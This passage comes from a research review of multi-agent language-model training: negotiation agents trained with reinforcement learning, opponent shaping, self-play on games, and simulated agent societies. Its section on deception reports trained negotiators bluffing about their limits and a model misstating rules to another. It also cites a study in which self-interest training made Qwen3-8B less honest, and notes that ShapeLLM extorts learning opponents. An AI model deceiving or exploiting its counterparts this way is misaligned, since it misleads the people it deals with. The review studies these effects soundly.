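| ShapeLLM | Moves only | They update several times for each of the shaper's updates | Yes |

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, learn the update rule itself to try to avoid both the inside information and the hand-written formula. After each match, a small network takes the agent's own record of the match, including the opponent's moves, and outputs a change to the agent's policy. They trained this network over full learning runs of 100 matches, against copies, ordinary learners and opponents that nearly always made the same move. The learned rule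 had the best average score across five games, in tournaments that included methods with access to opponents' policies or parameters. But when two copies played each other in training, each was credited with the pair's average payoff, so some of the cooperation may come from this shared reward. The agents were small networks, so the approach is also untested on language models.

Advantage Alignment requires access to the other agent's rewards during training. This is a minor problem for a developer that trains copies of its own model in simulation, because the developer can see all the rewards and the finished agent no longer needs them. The requirement matters more if agents from different companies keep learning from their dealings with one another, since a company is unlikely to reveal what its negotiating agent earns from each deal. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*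 (2026) explores one alternative, in which an agent models its opponent and every agent's rewards stay the same.

ShapeLLM can exploit agents that keep learning. Freezing an agent's weights after training would prevent this, but not extortion within a single game. The first network that Weis and colleagues' agents learned to extort had frozen weights, but it could still adapt during a game, which was enough to make it vulnerable.

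## What do models learn when they are trained to negotiate?

Suppose a buyer values a good at 100 and supplying it costs the seller 60. Any price in between benefits both, and the trade creates a total gain of 40. At a price of 70, the buyer gains 30, or 75% of the total, and the seller gains 10. Neither side knows the other's figure, so the buyer has a reason to understate the good's value and the seller has a reason to overstate its cost.

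A simple way to train a buyer is to reward it with its share of the gains:

R = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

The reward is zero if there is no deal. Suppose a buyer that offers up to 80 gets a deal at that price 90% of the time, while one that offers at most 65 gets a deal 60% of the time.

| Buyer's price | Chance of a deal | Average reward | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
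|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90% | 0.45 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| 65 | 60% | 0.525 | 21 | 3 | 24 |

Training will favour the harder line because it earns the buyer more, although the seller loses five times as much as the buyer gains. The harder line stops earning the buyer more only if the chance of a deal falls below about 51%.

Researchers were training neural networks to bargain in words before today's language models existed. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes two early systems. In *Deal or No Deal* (2017), Lewis and colleagues trained models to divide a set of items through written dialogue. In 2022, Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances, by combining a language model with a planning module that proposed moves. In 2024 tests on the NegotiationArena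 platform, language models that had not been trained to negotiate could raise their payoffs by about 20% by pretending to be desperate. The 2026 studies train general-purpose language models on the outcome of each deal.

### A buyer that learned to open low

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that trained the two programmers, trained a buyer with the reward above. The buyer and the seller both started as copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, but only the buyer learned. They haggled over real Amazon products for up to six rounds. In each turn, an agent wrote private reasoning, a message to the other side and a formal action, such as an offer or an acceptance.

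The software blocked any sale below the seller's cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from a seller that miscalculated. A buyer that offered more than its budget got a reward of −1. For some products no price could suit both sides, and the buyer's best option was to walk away with a reward of zero.

The buyer's tactics changed several times over 60 training updates. Before training, it opened with an offer close to its budget. In the first 12 updates, it learned to open far lower, which won it a larger share. By about update 20, it was opening so low that sellers refused, talks ran longer and the number of deals fell to its lowest point. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little, and deals recovered. From update 30, its opening offers fell again, but it still closed about 90% of the possible deals.

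Liu and colleagues attribute the last stage to better persuasion, but the buyer could also have learned when to raise its offer and by how much. They didn't test a buyer that sends only prices, so we can't tell how much the messages contributed.

One of the test products was a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer offered $50, then told the seller its maximum budget and paid all of it. The trained buyer offered $10, then $25, then $30, and said of the last offer, "I can go no higher." The seller accepted, which gave the buyer 79% of the gains from the trade.

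### Who gained from the training?

In a negotiation over a single price, a better negotiator can create value only by completing deals that would otherwise have failed. Everything else it gains comes from the other side. The table shows where the possible gains in each negotiation went on average, with the total set to 100. I calculated the figures from the deal rates, shares and rewards that Liu and colleagues report. GPT-5.4 was set to high reasoning effort.

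| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's gains | Seller's gains | Lost through failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | Qwen3-30B | 18 | 56 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-30B | 40 | 52 | 8 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | Qwen3-30B | 77 | 15 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 18 | 73 | 9 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | GPT-5.4 | 41 | 34 | 25 |

The trained buyer created some value against the seller it trained with, because it completed deals that the untrained model had lost. But most of its improvement came at the seller's expense. Compared with GPT-5.4 in the same role, it created no additional value and took 37 more points from the seller.

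The buyer had never negotiated with GPT-5.4 as the seller, so the last row tests whether its training transfers to a new seller. The trained buyer earned more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 did in the same role, but a quarter of its negotiations failed, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4. Its hard bargaining had worked with the training seller but was too aggressive for this one, and the buyer and seller's combined gains fell from 91 to 75.

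The published figures for the GPT-5.4 seller mistakenly give the same number for the buyer's average reward and its share of completed deals, which can't both be right if a quarter of the negotiations failed. The table is based on the rewards being correct. If the shares are correct instead, the trained buyer gained about 31 and GPT-5.4 about 17, so the trained buyer was still well ahead.

Persistence sometimes created value. When a prompt told the seller to refuse nearly every offer, the trained buyer still closed 40% of the deals, while GPT-5.4 closed about 7%. The seller got most of the gains in those deals.

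### Learning to hold out, then unlearning it

Bergemann and colleagues got a very different result from a similar reward. They used Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and trained them in two stages. The models first learned to imitate records of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself. They then practised against GPT-4.1, whose weights stayed fixed, as either buyer or seller. This second stage used GRPO and the reward

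R = 0.5 × valid format + 0.5 × working commands + 0.5 × consistency + share of the gains

Each part runs from 0 to 1. An agent loses consistency points if, for example, it accepts a worse deal than one it has already turned down.

The table shows two of the conditions, tested with GPT-4.1 and with o3-mini, which the models had not encountered in training. The buyer's share covers completed deals only.

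| Stage | 8B buyer's share, GPT-4.1 | 8B buyer's share, o3-mini | 14B seller's deal rate, GPT-4.1 | 14B seller's deal rate, o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.4% | 11.2% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| After imitation | 40.8% | 36.1% | 49.3% | 41.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 11.6% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms, and this carried over to o3-mini, but it left the larger seller worse off. Before training, this seller earned about 38 of every 100 points of possible gains against GPT-4.1. After imitation, sellers took up to 68% of the gains from a completed deal, depending on the product's price. Even at 68%, a seller that reaches a deal in 49.3% of its negotiations earns only about 34 of every 100 points, and about half of the possible gains are lost because no deal is made.

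After reinforcement learning, the model closed deals again but no longer won larger shares. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, because closing a deal can earn something for the share and walking away never does. This can't be the whole explanation, because walking away also earned zero in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the buyer learned to take a much larger share. Liu and colleagues used a bigger model and trained it against a copy of the original model instead of GPT-4.1. Bergemann and colleagues also gave 40% of the maximum reward for format and working commands, so the share counted for less. Neither study tests which of these differences matters.

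The reward had a clearer flaw in cases where no deal could benefit both sides. Suppose a buyer offers 55 to a seller with a cost of 60. The seller loses 5 by accepting and nothing by refusing, but the share part of the reward is zero either way. Against o3-mini, the 8B seller made a deal in 4% of such cases before any training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues suggest an explicit penalty for deals made at a loss, like the −1 in the reward for the buyer that haggled over Amazon products.

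They also ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five untrained models from 2025, which shows that tough opening offers don't always lead to fewer deals. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller. It took the largest share (77%) and closed the most deals (95.6%). Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, and it got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals. Opening high and then conceding seems to work better than either extreme, at least among these models.

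### One seller and three buyers

A seller with several possible buyers also has to decide whom to talk to. In a follow-up study, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen3-30B seller seven messages to divide among three buyers, with at most three for each. The buyers couldn't see one another's conversations, and all three ran on a fixed copy of the buyer the group had trained in its earlier study.

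One buyer could afford 40–55% of the list price, another 65–80% and the third 100–115%. Every buyer had to open with an offer of 25–30% of the list price, so that opening offers gave away little about budgets. The seller's reward was

R = (price − cost) / (list price − cost)

with a maximum of 1. No deal earned zero, and offering to sell below cost earned −1.

The seller learned in three stages over 72 updates. In the first 12, it stopped offering to sell below cost, which it had done in about a quarter of negotiations. From then until update 30, it learned to close more deals, but at prices near its cost and with whichever buyer was closest to agreeing. After that, its prices and its choice of buyer improved together. The share of deals that went to the buyer with the largest budget rose from 56% to 97%.

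The table compares the trained seller with GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort on products that neither had seen in training. "Margin" is the share of the gap between cost and list price that the seller kept in completed deals.

| Test | Seller | Deals | Margin | Deals with the richest buyer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three buyers | Trained Qwen3-30B | 82.8% | 70.0% | 99.5% | 0.58 |
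| Three buyers | GPT-5.1 | 68.0% | 18.1% | 38.2% | 0.12 |
| Five buyers | Trained Qwen3-30B | 70.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% | 0.54 |
| Five buyers | GPT-5.1 | 95.1% | 42.1% | 46.5% | 0.40 |

GPT-5.1 contacted nearly every one of the three buyers but usually sold to the wrong one. Liu and colleagues say the trained seller probes buyers for clues about their budgets, but a simpler strategy could do nearly as well in the three-buyer test. Only the richest buyer could pay more than 80% of the list price, so a seller that always held out for more than that would sell to nobody else. In one published transcript, the trained seller does begin by repeating the list price to each buyer.

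In the five-buyer test, budgets could range from 40% to 115% of the list price, which makes this shortcut less reliable. Buyers could also choose their own opening offers, and the richest buyer made the highest one 64% of the time. The trained seller's lead shrank. All of the buyers came from three points in a single training run, and one was the version the seller had trained against, although Liu and colleagues present them as unfamiliar. The test therefore shows that the seller can handle a different market, but gives little evidence of how it would do against other models or people.

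This seller can create value by choosing the right buyer, unlike a buyer haggling with a single seller. In the transcript, the seller's cost was $18.75 and the three budgets were $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37. A sale to the buyer with the largest budget creates a total gain of $19.62, while a sale to the middle one creates $7.08. The larger gain is also in the seller's interest, because the buyer who values the product most can pay the most for it. With five buyers, however, the trained seller failed to sell 29% of the time, compared with 5% for GPT-5.1. The results don't include the buyers' gains, so we can't tell whether better matching made up for the lost sales.

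The two studies also suggest that a trained negotiator's advantage may not last. The buyer had learned to take most of the gains from its seller. After the buyer stopped training, a new seller trained against it and took most of the margin. The new seller also benefited from competition among buyers, so the order of training isn't the only possible explanation.

### Knowing what the other side wants

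Negotiators can also create value when they have more than a price to settle. Suppose faster delivery costs the seller 1 and is worth 5 to the buyer. If the seller delivers faster and the price goes up by 3, both are better off by 2. To find trades like this, each side has to learn what the other cares about and ask for something in return.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested whether models not trained to negotiate do this. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, warranty and colour. In some conditions, one or both agents got a ranked list of the other's priorities. A score of 0 means the agent would do as well by walking away, and a score of 1 means it got its ideal contract.

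| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer and hurt the seller. In their reasoning, the agents usually identified the other side's priorities correctly, but the seller used what it knew to please the buyer without getting enough in return. For example, when the buyer got its preferred model or interior, it didn't pay noticeably more. The final price also depended far more on the first price mentioned than on how much either agent cared about price.

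Cosentino and colleagues then required the agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. When both sides were informed, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. Agents could propose a sensible exchange in one turn, but the other side often followed with a proposal for a different exchange.

Training on outcomes might teach models to use such information. The seller with three buyers learned to act on what it could infer about their budgets, which GPT-5.1 mostly failed to do. But it only had to find the buyer who would pay the most, which is much easier than making trade-offs among ten terms. Agents in all three training studies negotiated only a single price, so the studies don't show whether reinforcement learning can teach agents to find exchanges that benefit both sides.

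### Deals between more than two parties

When several parties negotiate, a deal between two of them can affect the others, and an agreement is useful only if the parties carry it out.

Researchers tested non-binding promises in a strategy game where players make private deals while racing to reach secret objectives. Across more than 1,100 games, some between models only and some with people, human players were less reliable partners than the language models and preferred simpler deals. People also bargained harder, accepting 56.3% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 67.6% for the models. Prompts based on these differences raised the models' win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%. Because the players were racing one another, the extra wins came at other players' expense.

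In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), six simulated countries negotiate tariffs and shares of one another's imports. Deals are binding but can still fail, because an exporter can promise more than it can deliver. The simulator checks each signed deal, applies it and then works out how much each exporter can deliver. For example, if an exporter with a capacity of 100 has signed deals for 80 and 70, and the two customers have equal priority, they receive about 53 and 47. A country's deal with one supplier also reduces the share of its imports left for the others.

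Each country's final score combines growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and whether it met its supply targets. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini with step-by-step instructions reached agreement in 75% of cases but scored only 57.1 out of 100. TACTIC, a more elaborate agent, used the same model but also recorded its deals and their results. It reached agreement in 85% of cases and scored 68.8, so agreement rates alone understate the difference between the two.

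TACTIC learns by carrying written lessons from one game to the next, without changing its weights. Over 20 games, its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2. But a version that forgot everything between games also improved, from 58.4 to 65.2, perhaps because later games were easier. The fair measure of what TACTIC learned is therefore the 8-point gap at the end, about half of its total improvement. Kong and colleagues designed the agent and the simulation together, so the approach may help less elsewhere.

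### Did training reward deception?

The trained buyer said "I can go no higher" when it had another $26 in its budget. The trained seller told one of its three buyers that it couldn't go below $34.99, then sold to another for $32.50. Its cost was $18.75. Neither study penalised deception or directly rewarded it, but both rewarded the prices that false statements helped to get. The transcripts show that the agents bluffed, but neither study measured how often, so we can't tell whether training made bluffing more common.

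The untrained models bluffed too. In the cologne negotiation, the seller claimed that it couldn't go below $30, about $7 above its cost. People who haggle often make such claims and expect to hear them, and a bluff about one's own limit does less damage than a lie about the product. But the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. An agent that learns to get better prices by making false claims has no reason to limit them to its budget, as Trust-and-Split showed when a small model misstated the rules of the game to a larger one.

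Bergemann and colleagues didn't measure honesty either. Their consistency score deducts points when an agent bluffs by rejecting an offer as too low and later accepts a worse one, but not when the bluff works.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) measured honesty in bargaining where one side knows more than the other. Training Qwen3-8B to maximise its own gains made it a stronger but less honest negotiator in both roles. The reward did not refer to deception, and a penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent the drop in honesty. The less informed agents were also somewhat too trusting. When both sides trained together, they settled into a one-sided outcome that destroyed much of the value of trading. This is the strongest evidence that rewarding an agent only for its own gains encourages lying, though it comes from one small model.

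None of these studies tried penalizing lies, though a penalty would be fairly easy to add to the simulations. The software already has each side's true limit, so it could check a claim such as "my maximum is $30" against the real budget. Vaguer claims, such as calling a price fair, would be much harder to check. An agent penalized for lying could still refuse to reveal its limit, open low and concede slowly, so it might keep much of its bargaining strength.

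## What does competition against copies of itself teach a model?

A model that trains against a fixed opponent eventually finds that opponent's weaknesses and has little left to learn from it. A model also learns little from an opponent that is far too strong, because it never wins and so has no successes to reinforce. In *self-play*, a model trains against current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Systems trained this way surpassed the best human players at Go and chess. Researchers now use self-play on language models, partly because they hope that reasoning practised in games will carry over to mathematics and science.

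### Why self-play suits zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy that no opponent can beat is safe even against opponents absent from training. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone. Two training runs may produce different unbeatable strategies, but neither will lose to the other on average.

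Self-play pushes a model towards such a strategy, because a copy will learn to exploit any weakness. It can also cycle through strategies. If the copy mostly plays rock, the learner moves to paper, the next version moves to scissors, and the one after that returns to rock. Each version beats the last without getting any closer to the safe mixture. Also playing against earlier copies, as the Advantage Alignment agents did, makes cycling less likely. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, note that the formal guarantees cover only certain zero-sum games and assume enough model capacity and computation.

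The guarantee fails when both sides can gain. Suppose two agents meet in a corridor, and each gets a point if both keep left or both keep right. One training run may produce a model that keeps left, and another a model that keeps right. Each model gets the point when paired with a copy of itself, but the two models score nothing when paired with each other.

### One game with three objectives

Liao and colleagues tested how much this matters for language models. They used Deal or No Deal, in which two players value books, hats and balls differently, discuss how to divide them, and then each privately submit a list of the items they will take. If the two lists don't add up exactly to the shared pool, both players get nothing. The reward for player 1 was

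R₁ = X + λY

where X is player 1's points and Y is player 2's. Setting λ to 0 rewards players for their own points, 1 makes the game fully cooperative, and −1 makes it zero-sum.

In each round of training, Liao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against a copy of itself, then fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average scores. They ran up to ten rounds and also had people play against the models. Scores in the second row count both players' points.

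| Objective | Score with a copy | Score with people | Final agreement rate with a copy | Final agreement rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 | 96.4% | 76.5% |
| Combined points (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 | 91.0% | 64.0% |

Much of what the models learned carried over to games with people, but they had mostly learned to follow the rules and reach valid agreements. The original model did so in only 6.8% of games with a copy of itself. When each player played for their own points, scores in games with people that ended in a deal didn't rise during training. In the cooperative version, 90% of games with a copy reached an outcome that neither player could improve on without hurting the other, compared with 38% of games with people. Some of that gap comes from human error, since people didn't always read the models' long messages in full.

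The zero-sum version produced a private convention like the one in the corridor. The model learned to submit the items that the other player should receive. Suppose the pool is three books, two hats and a ball, and the players agree that the model gets the books. The model then claims the hats and the ball. A copy would claim the books, so the two lists would add up to the full pool, with the shares swapped. A person claims the hats and the ball as agreed, so the lists clash and both players get nothing. In preliminary tests with people, about 95% of games ended without a deal.

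Self-play did worst in the version of the game where the theory is most favourable, but the theory guarantees only that a player won't lose. A player who never makes a deal in this version scores zero, which is the most any player can be sure of. Few games produced a positive score to learn from, so Liao and colleagues also trained the model on agreements that scored zero, and it learned an odd way to agree.

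In later experiments, reinforcement learning changed the models' strategies as well as their grasp of the rules. Examples include Piche and colleagues' greedy agents and the buyer that learned to make a low first offer.

### One model in both seats

In *SPIRAL*, another group (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had one model play both sides of three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a betting game with three cards) and a trading game in which players value wood and gold differently. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the prompt tells the model which player it is.

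Many games favour one seat, so SPIRAL keeps a separate baseline for each seat in each game. Suppose a win scores +1, a loss scores −1, and the first player wins 70% of the time with no draws. The first seat then averages +0.4 and the second −0.4. A single baseline would subtract nothing, because the average over both seats of a zero-sum game is zero.

| Seat and result | Frequency | Advantage with one baseline | Advantage with separate baselines |
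|---|---|---|---|
| First player wins | 70% | +1 | +0.6 |
| First player loses | 30% | −1 | −1.4 |
| Second player wins | 30% | +1 | +1.4 |
| Second player loses | 70% | −1 | −0.6 |

When both seats share one baseline, training tends to reinforce whatever the first player writes and discourage whatever the second player writes, however well each plays. These effects cancel out over enough games, but they add noise to every update. When each seat has its own baseline, its advantages average zero, and a win from the weaker seat counts for more than a win from the stronger one.

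The baseline is a running average, which SPIRAL updates after each game:

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R

When Liu and colleagues removed the separate baselines, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning and gave little more than a move, such as "bet". Its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

A running-average baseline needs many plays of the same game. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained on hundreds of variants of 29 games, most of them written by GPT-5, so each variant came up only a few times. Its baseline averages a variant's latest results with a prediction based on the rules, the board size and the player's seat.

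SPIRAL's models improved on tests unrelated to the games. The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The middle column is for models that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned to imitate 25,000 winning games played by the larger Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before training | Imitating a larger model's games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
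| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three *base models*, which had little or no training in following instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two gained 2.0 and 1.4.

Models trained against fixed opponents improved less than the self-play model. A model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite won none of its games early on and 62.5% by the end, while the self-play model won 51% to 52% of its games against a slightly older copy of itself throughout training. Liu and colleagues argue that this constant challenge explains why the self-play model improved more.

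### Adding a cooperative game

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about their cards. Unlike SPIRAL's base models, Qwen3-4B had already learned to follow instructions and reason at length.

Like MAGRPO, the method that trained the two programmers, MARSHAL credits each turn only with the rewards from that turn onwards. Suppose a Hanabi team earns 0, 1, 0 and 1 over four of an agent's turns. The totals from each turn onwards are 2, 2, 1 and 1, so the last turn gets no credit for the card played on the second. MARSHAL then subtracts from each total the average of these totals for the same seat in the same game.

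The model that trained on all three games also improved on games it hadn't seen. Yuan and colleagues report gains of 28.7% on Leduc Hold'em, a more complex poker game, and 22.9% on a harder version of Hanabi. Training against a fixed expert produced narrower skills. A model trained that way did better than the self-play model at tic-tac-toe but worse at Connect Four, and one trained on Kuhn poker scored zero on every other game.

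Removing either of the two changes to the advantage usually hurt performance on unfamiliar games, but the tic-tac-toe model won more often as first player without the separate averages for each seat. Separate averages made little difference in Hanabi, where both seats get similar results.

Yuan and colleagues then put the trained models into two kinds of prompted team, one that debates and one, built with AutoGen, that cooperates. The table gives average scores on seven tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

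| Training | Alone | In a debate | In an AutoGen team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| SPIRAL | 63.8 | 73.4 | 80.1 |
| Tic-tac-toe only | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn poker only | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Small Hanabi only | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three games | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

The model trained on all three games did best in both teams, scoring 3.5 and 3.0 points higher than the untrained model. On hard science questions, its debates also had fewer failures between agents, such as one agent ignoring a teammate's input. Since the model gained only 2.1 points when working alone, these results suggest that it learned something about working with others.

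Yuan and colleagues also conclude that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for teamwork. The debate scores fit this, but in the AutoGen team the model trained on poker scored the same as the one trained on Hanabi. The differences also depend on few questions. In the AutoGen team, five more correct answers on two short mathematics contests account for about 2.1 of the 3.0 points gained.

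### Does playing games improve general reasoning?

In SPIRAL's control experiments, imitating winning games helped less than self-play, so seeing games in the right format can't fully explain the gains. Training against an opponent that moved at random made the model collapse, so not every reward produces those gains.

But Liu and colleagues didn't compare self-play with reinforcement learning on anything other than games. Almost any training that rewards a base model for reasoning and then giving a readable answer might raise its scores, and several results point this way:

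- Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%. The model was probably making many illegal moves.
- An instruction-tuned model with no self-play training won 57.6% of its games against Gemini across six games, close to the 59.5% of the self-play model.
- Training on Kuhn poker alone produced 9.4 of the 10.5 points that Qwen3-4B-Base gained on the reasoning tests. A three-card game seems more likely to bring out reasoning that the model could already do than to teach it much that is new.

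Li and colleagues provide the most useful comparison. They trained some models to imitate Qwen3-32B playing SPIRAL's three games and others to imitate it solving ordinary reasoning problems, using the same number of tokens for each group. They then trained the game-playing models further through self-play. The scores are averages over 13 tests.

| Model | Before training | Imitation on ordinary problems | Imitation on SPIRAL's games | Self-play after imitation on games |
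|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 63.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 42.9 |

For the first three models, games worked about as well as ordinary problems. Most of the gain came from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, and self-play added 0.4 to 1.9 points. Mistral-Nemo gained nothing from the games. Self-play can add less after imitation than it can to an untrained model, so these small gains don't contradict SPIRAL's larger ones.

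Li and colleagues also tested the effect of answer format by removing the reasoning from the training examples and keeping only the final move. Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell to 28.8, so the answer format alone doesn't explain the improvement. But this training also taught the model to answer without reasoning, so the test doesn't show how much a base model gains just from learning to reason before answering. More variety in the games did help. With their larger collection, imitation raised the same model's score to 62.5 and self-play raised it to 64.9.

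For *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL with its official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. The average across the original eight tests rose by about 4.4 points instead of 10.5, and one mathematics test accounted for half of the smaller gain. Scores on one contest didn't change, and on another they fell from 50% to 45%. The rerun seems to have used much less computation, about 30 GPU-hours compared with 200, which may explain part of the shortfall.

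In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, SPIRAL raised the score of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B by 3.0 points, but the whole gain came from two of the seven tests. On one of them, a set of algebra questions called AQUA, the model scored 39.8% alone and 80.7% in a debate before SPIRAL training. Debate is unlikely to double a model's ability at algebra, so the low score probably reflects how the test was set up or how the model formatted its answers.

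Feng and colleagues suspect that rewarding only wins reinforces tricks that work in one game along with reasoning that works anywhere. In their method, GPT-4 reads each game and the advantage becomes

A × φ + 0.2ψ

where A is SPIRAL's advantage, φ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for general reasoning, and ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning develops over the game. "King beats Queen" gets a low φ, while working out the expected value of each option gets a high one. This raised the average about 5.8 points above their rerun of SPIRAL. Because GPT-4 was now rewarding good reasoning directly, the extra gain says little about what winning games teaches.

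Self-play on simple games can improve a small base model's test scores, but the evidence that it teaches new reasoning is weak. A better test would be to train one instruction-tuned model by reinforcement learning on games and another on ordinary puzzles, giving both the same amount of computation and the same format rewards. If the two improved equally, the main advantage of games would be that they supply endless practice without anyone having to write the problems.

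## What emerges in simulated societies of language models?

In a *social simulation*, researchers put several agents in an invented setting, such as a town, and record what they do over many turns. The models' weights usually stay fixed, unlike in self-play, which changes them over thousands of games. When they do, any change during a run must come from what the agents read and remember, or from which agents remain in the population.

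### How a simulated town works

The usual design goes back to *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University simulated a small town of 25 agents. Each agent has a *persona*, a short description of its name, job and character. The software also keeps a record of what the agent sees and does, called its *memory*. This record soon gets too long for a prompt, so a *retrieval* step selects a few entries. *Generative Agents* favoured memories that were recent, important or related to the current situation. The agents also drew general conclusions from their memories and stored those too. Each agent then makes a *plan* and chooses an action, and the *environment*, an ordinary program, determines the result.

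The town became known for a Valentine's Day party. The researchers gave one agent the idea, and the agents spread the invitations without a script.

GovSim's fishery is a narrow example, built around one shared resource. Later simulations are longer or larger. Project Sid (2024) ran large populations of agents in Minecraft for four hours, and the agents took up different jobs and spread a religion. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a town of ten agents that runs for 15 days, with more than 40 locations and 120 tools. The program accepts votes only from agents at the town hall.

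So much happens in a town like this that it is hard to find the cause of anything. Simpler settings give clearer results.

### Agreeing on a name

A *convention* is an arbitrary choice that works because everyone makes it, such as driving on the left. Researchers use the *naming game* to study how conventions form. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play it, usually in populations of 24.

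In each interaction, the software picks two agents at random and shows each a list of letters in random order. Each agent chooses one letter as its "name". If the names match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt contains the choices and results from its last five interactions. The prompt doesn't mention a population, and agents earn no points for wider agreement.

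Every population settled on a single name when there were ten letters to choose from. Three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds, and Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 also agreed.

A version with two names, Q and M, shows how this happens. Llama 3.1 70B kept its name 99.4% of the time after a match and switched to its partner's name 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. These two habits alone can't produce agreement, because two mismatched agents that both switch just swap names. One name gains an advantage when agents have longer memories. The table shows two memories that are mirror images of each other.

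| First interaction | Second interaction | Chance of playing M next |
|---|---|---|
| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | 54.9% |
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | 84.8% |

The agent leans towards M in both cases. If the model treated the letters alike, the two percentages would add up to 100. In the first interaction, when memories are empty, the chance of playing M is 50.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. In the third, it is 56.3%, averaged over the eight most likely memories. Once M is slightly more common, it produces more matches, and agents stick with names that match.

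Ashery and colleagues describe this as a group bias that arises from unbiased individuals. More precisely, the individuals have a bias that appears only after certain histories. Testing one agent with an empty memory would miss it, but testing an agent with invented histories could find it. Other biases are visible from the start, as when the list contained the whole alphabet and individual agents overwhelmingly chose A, as did the population.

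The researchers then tried to overturn a convention by adding *committed* agents, who always played the other name. The share needed ranged from about 2% with Llama 3 70B, or one agent in 48, to 67% with Llama 2 70B. Overturning the name that a population favoured took more committed agents than overturning the other one. Populations of Llama 3.1 70B agents abandoned their less favoured name without any committed agents. The 2% figure comes from agents with a memory of three interactions instead of five, so part of the range may be due to this difference in memory.

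### A thousand agents and two letters

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) removes both the points and the memory. Half the agents start with the letter k and half with z. The software picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of all the others with their current letters, and asks it to choose which letter to support. The prompt doesn't tell the agents to agree.

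In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For nearly every model, the chance of choosing a letter follows the formula

P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

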